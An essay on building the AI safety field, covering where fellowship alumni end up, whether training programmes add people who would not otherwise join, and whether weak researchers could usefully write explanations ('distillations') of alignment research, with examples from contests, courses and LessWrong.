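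What counts as working on AI safety also matters. In the 2024 MATS survey, 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or the related problem of AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS also followed a group of 36 who had stayed on for an extension phase that year. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6 percent (about two people) were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 percent were pursuing a PhD, and 17 percent had found no job. Five months is early, so many of them probably found jobs later.

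For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay compiled profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and also found that around 80 percent were still in AI safety. Collecting profiles avoids the problem of people not answering a survey. But Clay later said he had used no formal definition of AI safety work and had been "eyeballing it a bit". More than one in ten fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so some who stayed in the field were still in training.

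BlueDot's results are harder to judge. It advertises that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role and no account of how BlueDot counted them. The roughly 1,000 full-time safety workers would be about 14 percent of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot reached. Both figures could be right, since an impactful role needn't be in AI safety and some of the people reached may not have graduated. 80,000 Hours credited BlueDot with nearly 100 careers by assuming that the course made each of those 1,000 people about 10 percent more likely to join the field. Assuming 2 percent would reduce the credit to 20 careers, and no measurement supports either percentage.

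Founders are the alumni who could do the most good or harm, but there is less information about them. Habryka predicted that most young people whom the field encouraged to start an organisation would end up selling training environments to the big AI companies, with only a vague connection to safety. Kidd knew of two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, and about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only just become profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more such start-ups within one or two years.

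### What would have happened anyway

Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertising. LASR Labs, for instance, said in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni were working in the field, and Talos gave its 70 percent figure in an appeal for donations.

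Placing a trainee in a job adds to the field only if the trainee wouldn't otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in AI safety. If 60 of the 100 best rejected applicants do too, the programme has brought in about 20 people. If half of those 20 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, it has added 10. A programme that picks people already determined to enter the field can therefore have a high placement rate but very little effect. In MATS's alumni survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend.

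MATS says it mainly aims to speed people up. In the same survey, 10 percent said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. Fellowships can also save employers some of the work of finding and testing candidates, which is a benefit even when every fellow would have found a job anyway.

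In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who responded, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only move one candidate ahead of another. The survey was voluntary, and more successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

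Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups should be about equally good, so most of the difference in their later careers would be due to the programme. Programmes already have the application scores, and most of the career information is public. But one cohort would be too small. If 80 percent of 60 fellows and 60 percent of 60 near-misses worked in AI safety, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points. She therefore suggested combining data from several programmes.

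Others wanted a randomised trial. Kidd objected that every cohort mattered because human-level AI might be only a few years away, and that mentors were volunteers who wouldn't accept fellows they hadn't chosen. MATS's most important results also take six to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to randomising admissions, but they don't apply to comparing past applicants.

Someone who works with ML4Good, which also runs training programmes in AI safety, objected that the comparison would miss the people who matter most. They said that the organisers mainly expect results from the best three people in a group of 15, and that no rejected applicant resembles those three. In reply to another commenter with a similar worry, Thomas-Walters said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without a fellowship. Both points seem right, so a funder could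 use the comparison to decide whether to add ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist. After reading the audit, ML4Good published its own assessment, in which it reported the response rate and the full cost per outcome, and tried to allow for people who hadn't answered. ML4Good had no comparison group but planned one for the next cohort.

### Bergal's case for recruiting more people

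Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that recruiting and training people is worth expanding now. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on careers being easy to influence, and Bergal thinks they are. She also argues that many of the people now joining technical and policy organisations would achieve more by starting training organisations or joining them early.

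Her main evidence is a 2023 survey in which her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Without being given a list, 60 percent named a programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours and 12 percent a conference on effective altruism. MATS, which was still new, got 2 percent. Yudkowsky's writing got 11 percent, more than any other author's.

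Bergal warns that the sample wasn't representative. Her team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was asking. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. The survey also left out people who had tried AI safety and given up, and it couldn't count anyone whom a bad university group had put off. The survey is good evidence that people in the field credit these programmes, but it doesn't show how many of them would have entered it anyway.

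The personal accounts that Bergal collected vary on this point. Marius Hobbhahn said Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thought that knowing people in Oxford who already worried about AI had made her take it seriously perhaps six months earlier. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy, would probably have entered the field anyway, but became useful much faster. Bergal chose these people because they were doing work she considered valuable, so their accounts show that such effects are possible but not how common they are.

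She also observed that a few books and blogs had been extremely influential, but that most people who produce written or video content should expect to reach a small audience. Events and training programmes, by contrast, could help even when they weren't exceptionally good, partly because they let newcomers talk to people already doing the work. If that is right, lower average quality matters less for retreats than for essays. It would also mean that most mediocre essays have little effect, not that they do harm.

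Some objections concern who responds to persuasion. The AIRCS workshop organiser whose clearest recruit had gone to OpenAI called such efforts low-information, high-leverage bets, because one conversation can change what a near-stranger works on for decades. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about what needs doing. That would also be adverse selection, and no admissions test would catch it if the recruiting itself attracted the wrong people. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since they have high standards and good alternatives.

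Bergal accepts that recruiters can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, alienating potential allies or giving influence to people who misuse it. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been a large donor to effective altruism. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harm. She is defending her own work, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. But she knows more than most critics about what the money paid for.

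One reader asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety, and said dozens of people seemed to feel pressure to switch whatever their skills. A field-builder replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and knew of two doctors from public health who were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. But recruiters rarely count what people would have achieved in their old careers, which could be a great deal for a doctor.

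Recruiting also takes time, and dangerous AI may arrive soon. When a reader asked whether that was a reason to prefer direct work, Bergal answered that people often start doing useful work within a year, even some university students. Another commenter expected that perhaps half of those who start in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and said they would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting. Someone else replied that very little of the good that people in AI safety do comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what anyone could do about it. The commenter who made the prediction agreed that it applied much less to policy and communication.

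## Comparative advantage: why a weak researcher may be a useful explainer

Some people turned away by research programmes might do more for the field by explaining other people's research than by attempting their own. One reader of *Call For Distillers* thought this was true of a fairly large group of people who want to become alignment researchers but wouldn't be good enough to achieve much. Even if strong researchers explain things better, these people can have a comparative advantage in explaining, because doing it takes them away from less of other valuable work.

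### One researcher and one explainer

Suppose that in a month A can do 4 units of research or write 8 explanations, while B can do half a unit of research or write 4 explanations. The field wants six explanations a month. If A and B each split the month evenly between the two jobs, they write the six explanations and do 2.25 units of research. If B spends the whole month on explanations, A can write the other two in a quarter of the month and do 3 units of research in the rest.

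| Arrangement | A's research | B's research | A's explanations | B's explanations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split their time | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 research, 6 explanations |
| B only explains, A fills the gap | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 research, 6 explanations |

The field gets the same number of explanations and a third more research, even though A is better at both jobs. It loses half a unit of research for each explanation A writes, but only an eighth of a unit for each one B writes. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about two people sharing the housework. If one is much better at cooking and only slightly better at cleaning, she should cook and the other should clean.

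B's drafts may contain mistakes, so A has to check them. Without B, A would spend three quarters of the month writing six explanations and have time for 1 unit of research. A draft from B saves A time only if correcting it takes less than the eighth of a month A would need to write the explanation, or two and a half days if the month has 20 working days. If correcting takes half as long as writing, A does 2 units of research.

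The limit is stricter if B would otherwise have done useful research. For each explanation, the field then loses B's eighth of a unit as well as the time A spends checking. Together these must be less than the half unit A would lose by writing the explanation, so correcting must take less than three quarters of the time that writing does. If B's research would have been useless, the field loses nothing when B gives it up to write explanations, and if it would have been harmful, the field gains even before anyone reads them.

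### Two hundred explainers

If there were 200 people like B, the arrangement would make sense for only two of them. Together they could write 800 explanations a month, but the field needs only six. If correcting a draft takes A half as long as writing one, the first B raises A's research from 1 unit to 2, and a second, who needs to write only two explanations, raises it to 2.5. The other 198 have nothing left to explain. If they all wrote anyway, A could correct at most 16 drafts a month, and only by giving up research, so readers would have to find what they need among 784 unchecked drafts. However quickly a language model could produce drafts, the same limit would apply if A had to check them.

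Real demand isn't fixed at six, since a mathematics student and a civil servant need different explanations of the same idea. But each further explanation is usually worth less than the last. Wentworth, who wrote *Call For Distillers*, had earlier given a general rule in the comments on his post *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*. Under this rule, each product is valued by what everyone together would have to give up to make one more of it, and each person makes whatever is worth most at those values. Leaving checking aside, B should explain as long as one more explanation is worth more than an eighth of a unit of research, and A should explain only if it is worth more than half a unit. Each new explainer lowers the value of a further explanation, and once that value falls below an eighth of a unit, even B should stop.

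By the numbers in the example, B should then go back to research, and 200 people like B would do 100 units a month, 25 times as much as A. Anyone who believes that should want to recruit them as researchers. Critics of growth think that small contributions don't add up to the idea the field needs, or that weak research does damage. If they're right, most of the 200 should do something else entirely, such as running an organisation or working in another field. A commenter on Wentworth's post observed that comparative advantage gives very weak career advice once a person could produce more than two things.

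Wentworth also noted that the rule relies on the usual assumptions of economic models, including that one person's output doesn't depend on another's. Explaining breaks this assumption. B needs A's corrections, which makes explainers less useful than the simple example suggests, but A's colleagues may also do better research after reading what B wrote, which makes explainers more useful.

### Research debt and the call for distillers

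Wentworth recommended an earlier essay, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which is mainly about how good explanations benefit other researchers. Olah and Carter compared learning a field to climbing a mountain, and argued that much of the climb is unnecessary because researchers publish ideas before anyone has digested them, with poor explanations and awkward notation. Everyone who comes later has to do the missing work. They called this research debt, the scientific equivalent of "technical debt", which is programmers' term for software that was quick to write but causes trouble later.

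The debt grows with the number of readers, because an author explains an idea once but every reader has to understand it. If N researchers all try to follow each other's work, each spends roughly

a + bN

hours, where a is the time spent explaining one's own idea and b the time spent understanding someone else's. Suppose a hasty explanation takes 10 hours to write and 1 hour to understand, while a careful one takes 30 hours to write and half an hour to understand. In a field of 10 people, hasty explanations cost each person 20 hours and careful ones 35. In a field of 100, hasty ones cost 110 hours and careful ones 80. The careful explanations start to pay at 40 people. So a growing field has more use for explainers, and without them, according to Olah and Carter, people retreat into narrow specialities and the field breaks up.

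Lizka's *Distillation and research debt* brought the essay to the EA Forum in March 2022 and asked readers to consider distillation as a career. Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* followed a few weeks later. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers explain their work badly, and that even the better writers take a long time to do it, which delays their next results. He gave one of his own posts as an example. He had worked out the rough mathematics about two months before publishing the post, wasn't very happy with the explanation even then, and still hadn't written anything that explained well why the result was interesting.

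*Call For Distillers* describes two jobs. An independent distiller takes research that others have published, explains what it is for, invents new examples and finds the simple idea behind the argument. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, whose YouTube videos about alignment are for a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind, though people in the field had found them useful too. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see the work, and a good example can also speed up the research itself. Wentworth thought the hardest part of becoming an adjunct was finding a team. His example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up some of the ideas of Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher.

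Both jobs require someone who can come up with examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument, pick out its central idea, and convey it in words or drawings. Wentworth also wanted distillers to do most of the work of getting ideas from the researcher to the reader, so that neither had to put in much effort. Likewise, B in the example is useful only if A can correct the drafts quickly.

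None of this describes a weak researcher. Wentworth believed Xu had taken up distilling intending to do technical research later, and expected many others to do the same. His call for distillers is stronger evidence that the field needed explainers than it is that people who fail at research can fill the role.

Later that April Wentworth tried the arrangement with *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022), a mathematical argument published without examples or motivation. It shows that if a system makes several decisions, each based on different information, and wastes nothing, then each decision must be the best on average given the information it is based on. Wentworth said that explaining this properly would take him about a full day, or three to four hours if a conversation had already got him thinking. A reader offered $500 for a good explanation.

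The person who took up the offer spent about three days on it, though understanding the mathematics took only two or three hours. Wentworth spent around two hours on drafts and conversations, about a quarter of the time he would have needed to write it himself, so the arrangement passed the test in the example. But saving him about six hours took the explainer three days, which makes sense only if an hour of the explainer's time is worth less than a quarter of an hour of Wentworth's.

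The explainer wasn't satisfied with the result, because the point had come to seem fairly obvious and the explanation too long. The explainer concluded that Wentworth was a poor choice to help, since he already wrote better than most researchers, and that it would be more valuable to explain Christiano's famously opaque posts, or ideas that busy researchers never write down. The reader who had offered the money spent two hours on the two posts, but gave up because they couldn't get far enough into the subject to judge the explanation.

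### Whether explaining is itself research

Several readers of Wentworth's call doubted that research and explanation are separate jobs, as they are in the example. One pointed out that researchers, like explainers, often begin by reading something that confuses them and then work out why, though they don't always write down how they got there. Someone trying to explain a paper may also do original research by discovering that it contains a mistake or that its main claim is false.

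Something like this happened with Wentworth's mathematical argument. One person who planned to explain it asked about probabilities that seemed to be missing from some of the sums, and Wentworth confirmed that he had left them out by mistake. The person who did explain it couldn't see why the argument needed several decisions rather than one. Wentworth admitted that his first answer wasn't very good and gave another, but he hadn't yet found an example to prove one of its claims. The explainer then proposed an example with ten possible worlds, and later corrected its numbers. None of this was a major discovery, but it improved the argument as well as its presentation.

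A mathematician in the same discussion said that authors in arithmetic geometry are expected to explain themselves fully, while incomplete explanations are normal in enumerative geometry. Incomplete explanations sometimes let people work faster, but they leave gaps in the foundations that cause trouble later, and authors can miss a critical point because they never wrote out the details. The mathematician was mainly complaining about a lack of rigour, which often goes together with poor explanation but isn't the same thing. If the complaint is right, though, a researcher who leaves all the explaining to someone else loses a way of finding errors.

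Olah and Carter went further and argued that a good explanation often has to transform an idea. This can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did, so they thought a field can't hand the work to "less skilled non-experts". They also thought that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. If they are right about all exposition, the case for using weak researchers as explainers fails, because B would be as bad at explaining as at research.

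But some kinds of explanation demand much more than others. *Exposition as science*, a 2022 post about how to improve explanations, gives Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook as a demanding example. Axler put off determinants, a standard tool in the subject, for as long as possible, which meant finding new proofs of many results. The post's writer asks whether such work differs much from research. The writer had also published solutions to about a third of the exercises in an analysis textbook by Terence Tao, with improvements such as a searchable page for each exercise, a section on how to approach the problem, and a way for readers to ask questions. The writer said that none of these ideas was hard to come up with or carry out, but that people who write solution manuals rarely bothered.

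Many explanations of alignment research probably need missing steps filled in more than they need a new perspective. One researcher complained that "distillation" was the wrong word for this work, because it suggests concentrating something. The researcher could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers needed the intermediate steps they left out. Someone can fill in those steps if they understand the idea and have the patience to write everything down, even if they couldn't have come up with it themselves. A weak researcher may well be able to do that, but it would be unwise to ask the same person for a new way of looking at the whole subject.

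### Whether weak researchers explain well

Commenting on Hazell's August 2022 call for distillers, a user called grant wrote that explaining and research need very similar skills. But grant also thought that someone new to a field could write a decent explanation, and that a senior researcher could check it in much less time than it would take to write one. Hazell agreed that the two skills were probably correlated, but not perfectly. He thought explainers would be better at simplifying and researchers at creative work and deep study, and said that many great academics struggle to make their main ideas clear to a general audience.

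The best evidence comes from universities, where the same people teach and do research. Hattie and Marsh (2004), in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching*, describe their earlier review of 58 studies, in which 498 correlations between research quality and teaching quality averaged 0.06. Differences in research quality therefore accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences in teaching quality. In their study of 182 academics at one university, the correlation between a teacher's student ratings and number of publications was 0.03.

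Students' ratings may reward easy marking, so *Are great teachers poor scholars?* (Figlio and Schapiro, 2017) measured teaching by what students did next. The study covered 15,662 first-year students at Northwestern University and 170 tenured academics who had taught them. It measured how well each teacher's students did in later courses in the subject, and how many students the teacher persuaded to major in it. Neither measure was related to the academics' research awards or to how often others cited their work. Teachers at the 75th percentile for students' later results were only one percentage point less likely to have won a research award than those at the 25th.

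A near-zero correlation is enough for the argument from comparative advantage. If research ability doesn't predict teaching ability, a weak researcher will on average teach as well as a strong one and give up much less research to do it. Such a researcher is better placed than B, who explains only half as fast as A. But as Hattie and Marsh stress, a zero correlation also means that many people are good at both or bad at both, so failing at research doesn't indicate a talent for explaining.

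The result may not carry over to alignment. Every academic in the Northwestern study had tenure at a leading university, so even the weakest researchers understood their subject well, while a rejected applicant to a research fellowship may not. Universities also rarely keep people who are bad at both research and teaching, which could hide a positive correlation between the two in the wider population. First-year courses mostly cover settled material with good textbooks, but a distiller often has to explain work that only its author understands.

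Hattie and Marsh also found that academics who spent more time on teaching weren't better teachers. Wentworth expected long-term specialists in distillation to become better at it than people who did it only for a while. They may, especially if readers tell them what was unclear, but the university evidence suggests that more hours alone aren't enough.

At Northwestern, teachers who attracted students to a subject were no better than others at preparing them for later courses (the correlation was –0.025). An alignment explainer with a large and enthusiastic audience may therefore not be teaching that audience much. A LessWrong commenter wrote that writers who don't understand the subject produce popular but misleading explanations, and that writers who can't imagine a beginner's point of view produce ones that experts love and beginners can't follow. Weak researchers are presumably more prone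 to the first mistake and strong researchers to the second.

Beginners can help with the second mistake without taking A's time. Another commenter suggested sitting next to someone from the intended audience while they read a draft and think aloud. This shows the writer where readers get lost. But a beginner can follow a false explanation, so A still has to check whether it is true.

### Status and pay

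B may not want to explain, even if B ought to. Wentworth illustrates comparative advantage with the dictator of a few islands under a trade embargo, who wants to build as much as possible but has to feed the builders. The dictator orders people to grow bananas if they would give up the least construction by doing so. Nobody can give such orders in alignment, so people choose between research and explaining partly by what they get from each.

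In grant's view, most people who would make good explainers become researchers instead, partly for status and impact. In the example where a draft takes half as long to correct as to write, B's move into research lowers the field's research from 2 units to 1.5, because A has to go back to writing all six explanations. B may still be better off if researchers get grants and respect and explainers don't.

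Olah and Carter thought that plenty of people wanted to distil research but had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, mainly because other researchers didn't count distillation as a real contribution. Some academics even disapprove of it. One of Wentworth's readers rewrote a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author. When the reader described the project on a forum for academics, several people called it plagiarism and said anyone who considered it was unfit to be a graduate student. Another commenter thought this reaction was unusual, and that academics generally like it when someone tries to understand their work.

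Explaining has some practical attractions. One of Hazell's readers pointed out that researchers often need to live near a research group, while explainers can work from anywhere. Wentworth thought newcomers could start by choosing some research and explaining it, and could soon show the results to a funder. But this makes explaining a convenient way into research. If the best explainers treat it as a step towards another job, as Wentworth believed Xu had, the field has to keep training new ones.

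Funders could change this by paying explainers properly. Wentworth later argued that good explainers should be unusually easy to identify, because even readers with less expertise can tell whether an explanation helped them. The main danger is that readers wrongly think they have understood, which they can test by using what they learned. If he is right, funders face less risk of adverse selection with explainers than with researchers. In his own experiment, however, the reader who had put up the $500 couldn't judge the result in two hours. Wentworth hadn't offered a bounty because he didn't want to judge the entries. Hazell made a similar objection when someone suggested paying $10 or $20 for short summaries of papers and posts.

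### Whether explainers bring in more researchers

Turning weak researchers into explainers is supposed to give them useful work without adding to the number of people doing weak research. But good explanations make a field easier to enter, and some readers will want to do research. Supporters of distillation often count this as a benefit. One wrote that clearer explanations would let people start research much earlier, and another recommended writing explanations as a project for people trying to enter the field.

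Suppose B's explanations let A do one extra unit of research a month, as in the case where correcting takes half as long as writing. Suppose they also attract some new researchers who are as able as B. Each recruit does half a unit of research a month, but supervising them takes a quarter of A's month, so A does one unit less. The field therefore loses half a unit per recruit, and two recruits cancel the benefit of having B explain. A recruit as able as A would more than make up for that loss.

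The effect on reading time can also go either way. In the earlier example with 100 researchers, careful explanations cut each person's reading time from 110 hours to 80. If the explanations also drew in enough people to bring the field to 160, reading time would return to 110 hours each. The field would then have 60 more researchers with the same reading time per person as before, which would help only if the newcomers did useful work.

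An explainer can influence who responds. A technical account of an unsolved problem, written for people who already work on alignment, will attract few beginners and may deter some by showing them how hard the problem is. A popular video that ends with an advertisement for a fellowship will attract many more. The adjunct role carries the least risk of recreating the original problem, because most of its benefit goes to a researcher already in the field. But it has the fewest places, since each adjunct needs a researcher or team willing to take them on.

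## What happened when many people wrote explanations

In *Call For Distillers* (2022), Wentworth asked for people who would make a job of explaining alignment research, but he mostly got individual explanations. A later reviewer thought that much of the response had consisted of contests and exercises at SERI MATS (now MATS), and that neither automatically produces dedicated explainers. There were also a few attempts to train or pay explainers.

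### A contest, a course and a shared website

Less than three weeks after the call, the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a student contest with a top prize of $2,500 for explaining an alignment post or paper. The organisers counted 165 people who filled in an interest form and 48 separate entries from 26 universities.

Five people who worked in alignment judged the entries, with two judges for each. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility, could add points for other merits, and gave an overall mark. Since some judges mark more harshly than others, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average. For 19 of the 48 entries, both judges gave scores above their own averages. Chance alone would have produced about 12 if each judge had scored half the entries above average, so the judges seem to have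 agreed to some extent about which explanations were better. But the scores only compared the entries with each other, so they don't show whether anyone needed the explanations.

The organiser spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest and other people spent about 70. The organiser advised anyone running another to allow more time for judging. Each of the 48 entries had two judges, so even if judging had taken up all 70 of the other people's hours, each reading would have averaged less than 45 minutes, which isn't long for finding a subtle mistake in a mathematical argument. The entrants probably spent far more time than the judges. Someone who added up the cost of a different effective altruism contest guessed that each entry took 15 to 50 hours. At 15 hours each, the 48 entries would have taken 720 hours, about five times what the organiser and judges put in.

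Nearly all the benefits the organiser listed were for recruiting. Some Berkeley students who had never been to the group's events joined its reading groups, and people asked for the winners' details to invite them to things. The winning entry explained one of Wentworth's research programmes, and its writer seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful, and a couple of other people said the same. The contest looks like a cheap way to find possible researchers, but there isn't much evidence that it helped many people understand alignment.

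*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (August 2022) describes a planned six-week trial course in explaining research, for three to five groups of three or four people. Participants would spend two weeks working out what makes an explanation useful and how to write one, three weeks studying a piece of research and writing it up, and a final week reviewing whether their ideas had worked. The organisers said they weren't sure what made a distillation great. Wentworth had seen an earlier version and told them to start again from scratch.

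They also had trouble saying what the course was about. One reader had taken distillation to mean presenting a single work, or a single person's ideas, more clearly or briefly. They thought some of the course's examples were just well-written conceptual research, and that the word had become "hopelessly stretched". An organiser replied that a distillation reinterprets existing research. On that definition, distillation is much closer to research, and a beginner is less likely to manage it in six weeks.

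Rob Miles had meanwhile started AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, a website that answers questions about the risk of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Volunteers wrote the first answers. In early 2023 the project offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, at a total cost of at most $37,500. According to *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, applicants had to write or improve answers for the site, send them to its reviewers, and comment on other people's drafts. The selectors could judge applicants on the work they would be paid to do, so they avoided some of the trouble MATS had with its coding test.

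A member of the fellowship team said that, as far as they knew, two earlier contests, one for arguments about AI safety and one for public materials, had no clear outlet for what people wrote. AISafety.info had one, and its writers also edited each other's answers, so ten people interested in one question could produce a single good page instead of ten for a reader to choose from.

By October 2023, after two rounds of the fellowship, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft, but the team still didn't think it was ready for Miles's YouTube audience. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, they asked forum readers to find problems first, starting with answers that were factually or logically wrong, especially in ways that weren't obvious. One reader who wasn't an expert in AI read the introduction as a beginner might. It began by saying that AI systems had grown increasingly capable,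 and the reader wanted to know what they were capable of and what kind of systems they were. Paid editors had worked on the site for six months by then, so evidently even skilled writers miss gaps that a single beginner can point out in minutes.

### What writers learned and what readers got

The reviewer of Wentworth's call thought some of the distillations that followed it were great, but many seemed mediocre, and the reviewer had started to flinch on seeing the word "distillation" in a title. Explaining something is a natural way to learn it, and the reviewer had probably recommended this to people in the past. But most of the people who did it weren't skilled yet, and the volume of their work made good distillations harder to find. The reviewer wasn't sure how much Wentworth contributed to this, because the field had seemed ready for a wave of such projects anyway.

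Readers' wariness of distillations is a small example of the market for lemons, except that readers spend attention rather than money. Once they expect distillations to be poor, good ones lose readers too, unless the title omits the word "distillation".

The LessWrong posts that link to Wentworth's call varied widely in score. An illustrated guide to finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to time and causation, had 174 points, while an explanation of Evan Hubinger's "training stories", written for SERI MATS, had 15. These scores depend on how much readers liked a post and how many people care about its subject, and may not reflect how much readers learned.

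Writers often gained more than their readers did. One alignment researcher had spent much of the previous five months on expository writing and suspected they had learned more from it than anyone else would. The same researcher had started in the field by writing unoriginal teaching material for a few months, and thought this was a great way to learn. Another commenter said that most of the distillations they had seen on LessWrong, including many of their own, were useful exercises but "completely useless for most other people".

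Suppose writing an explanation saves its writer 20 hours of study. If 400 people each spend three minutes on it before giving up, they lose 20 hours in total, which cancels the gain. The writer could have learned nearly as much by showing the explanation to a tutor and two friends. Most of the harm from crowding comes from publishing explanations widely, rather than from writing them. Hundreds of people could therefore write explanations to learn, without taking much of anyone else's time, if most of those explanations stayed within a course or study group.

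Writers publish to get comments from strangers, to have something to show a funder, and because knowing that people will read their work motivates them. The AISafety.info team cited this motivation as one attraction of its fellowship. A site that reviews drafts before publishing them can provide all three benefits without showing the public every first attempt, provided that it has enough reviewers.

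### Four ways to get better explanations

In May 2022, while the Berkeley contest was under way, the writer of the blog of textbook solutions described in *Exposition as science* predicted that it would produce "a bunch of mediocre explanations". The contest and Wentworth's call had been bothering this writer, who decided that they rested on a mistaken idea of why good explanations are scarce. The writer compared four strategies for getting more of them. Each makes sense on a different view of the cause:

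| Strategy | When it would work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Plenty of people can already explain well and only need a reason to start | Wentworth's call |
| Money | Capable people would explain if someone paid them, and funders can tell who they are | The Berkeley prizes |
| Mentorship | A few people explain well and can teach others in person | Reviewers helping new writers on AISafety.info |
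| Exposition as a science | Hardly anyone explains well reliably, but people can discover techniques and write them down | Trying to write the best possible solutions manual |

The critic thought that explaining depends heavily on taste, that basically nobody does it reliably well, and that it is hard to learn alone. If so, asking or paying more people to explain mostly gets more work from people who can't yet do it. The critic said that bright high school students write terrible explanations, just as they write terrible mathematical proofs. A university course or a few textbooks will usually fix their proofs, but there is no equivalent course for explanations.

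Mentors at least treat explaining as a skill that people have to learn. But a mentor can take only a few students, and what those students learn tends to stay within a small circle. The critic wanted to use all four strategies, with most of the effort going into the science.

The critic's later proposals show what such a science might involve. One is to give four kinds of examples when explaining a mathematical idea: obvious examples, surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples. For prime numbers, 7 is an obvious example and 8 is an obvious non-example. The number 2 is an example that may surprise a beginner because it is even, and 91 is a surprising non-example because it looks prime but equals 7 × 13. The critic found that textbooks mostly give obvious examples, which leaves students unsure where an idea stops applying. Other proposals were to tell a made-up story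 of how someone discovered the idea, to write as if for a children's picture book, and to have authors argue over an outline before anyone writes the textbook.

These suggestions are sensible, but the critic drew them from experience and hadn't tested whether readers learned more as a result. *Distill*, the journal that had published Olah and Carter's essay on research debt, was also a discouraging precedent. One commenter thought it already followed roughly this strategy, and another pointed out that it had gone on hiatus in July 2021, perhaps indefinitely.

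Wentworth broadly agreed with the criticism. He thought his call had been worth making because it took him little effort, but said it hadn't addressed the main obstacle to good distillations. He still had some hope that funding could help, since a funder needs only to find the few great explainers, and their work is unusually easy to judge. He also thought progress in learning to write good explanations should be fairly easy, because people can quickly see whether an explanation works and few people have studied how to write one.

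The contest partly supports him, since its judges agreed more often than they would have by chance. But the judges already knew a lot about alignment and scored the entries by reading them, so their scores don't show whether a beginner would understand the ideas correctly. Popularity doesn't show this either, because beginners can enjoy an explanation that misleads them.

A commenter on the critic's post suggested a market that would reward learning. Testers would set tasks and pay the students who did best, and the students would pay whoever's explanations had helped them most. The commenter noted that people might cheat, for instance by bribing testers to set tasks that suited their own students. Even so, the contest could have run a small version in 2022 by giving the ten best entries to new students and then giving those students problems to solve.

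### How LessWrong dealt with the volume

Explanations also competed with everything else people were writing about AI. In 2021, none of LessWrong's main topics accounted for more than 30 percent of its posts. From April 2022, posts about AI rose steeply while other topics stayed level, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a member of the site's team gave several likely causes: two alarming posts by Yudkowsky, impressive new models from Google and OpenAI, and recruiting projects such as SERI MATS, which had begun to bring in people who worked on AI safety full-time.

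The team didn't want to discourage work on what it considered the world's most urgent problem, but it worried that people with other interests would see only AI posts and leave. It also thought that AI required careful reasoning more than most subjects did, and that newcomers weren't learning it from the posts they saw. The site's introductory reading was about 400 posts long, so the team selected a set that someone could finish in a weekend. It also began featuring older posts about reasoning, and in January 2023 it gave that topic more prominence by default.

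Some people asked why the team didn't move the AI posts to the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work. The team replied that the Alignment Forum was meant for especially good posts that people could show to professional colleagues, and that moving all the AI posts there would defeat that purpose.

One LessWrong reader said there was too much about AI to read all of it, so they read almost none of it and visited the site less. When they skimmed a post, the idea usually seemed familiar. Most posts didn't cite earlier work as academic papers do, so the reader couldn't tell whether the author had something new to add, was trying to explain an old idea better, or had reinvented it without knowing. Not knowing which, the reader usually gave up on the post.

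This is a particular problem for explanations, which repeat known ideas on purpose, so a good one looks at first glance like the work of someone who hasn't read the literature. The reader wanted authors to say what they were building on and what was new, and expected this to produce fewer and better posts. Authors who know the earlier work could do this in a single line at the top. Those who don't would have to look for it, and might find that a good explanation already exists.

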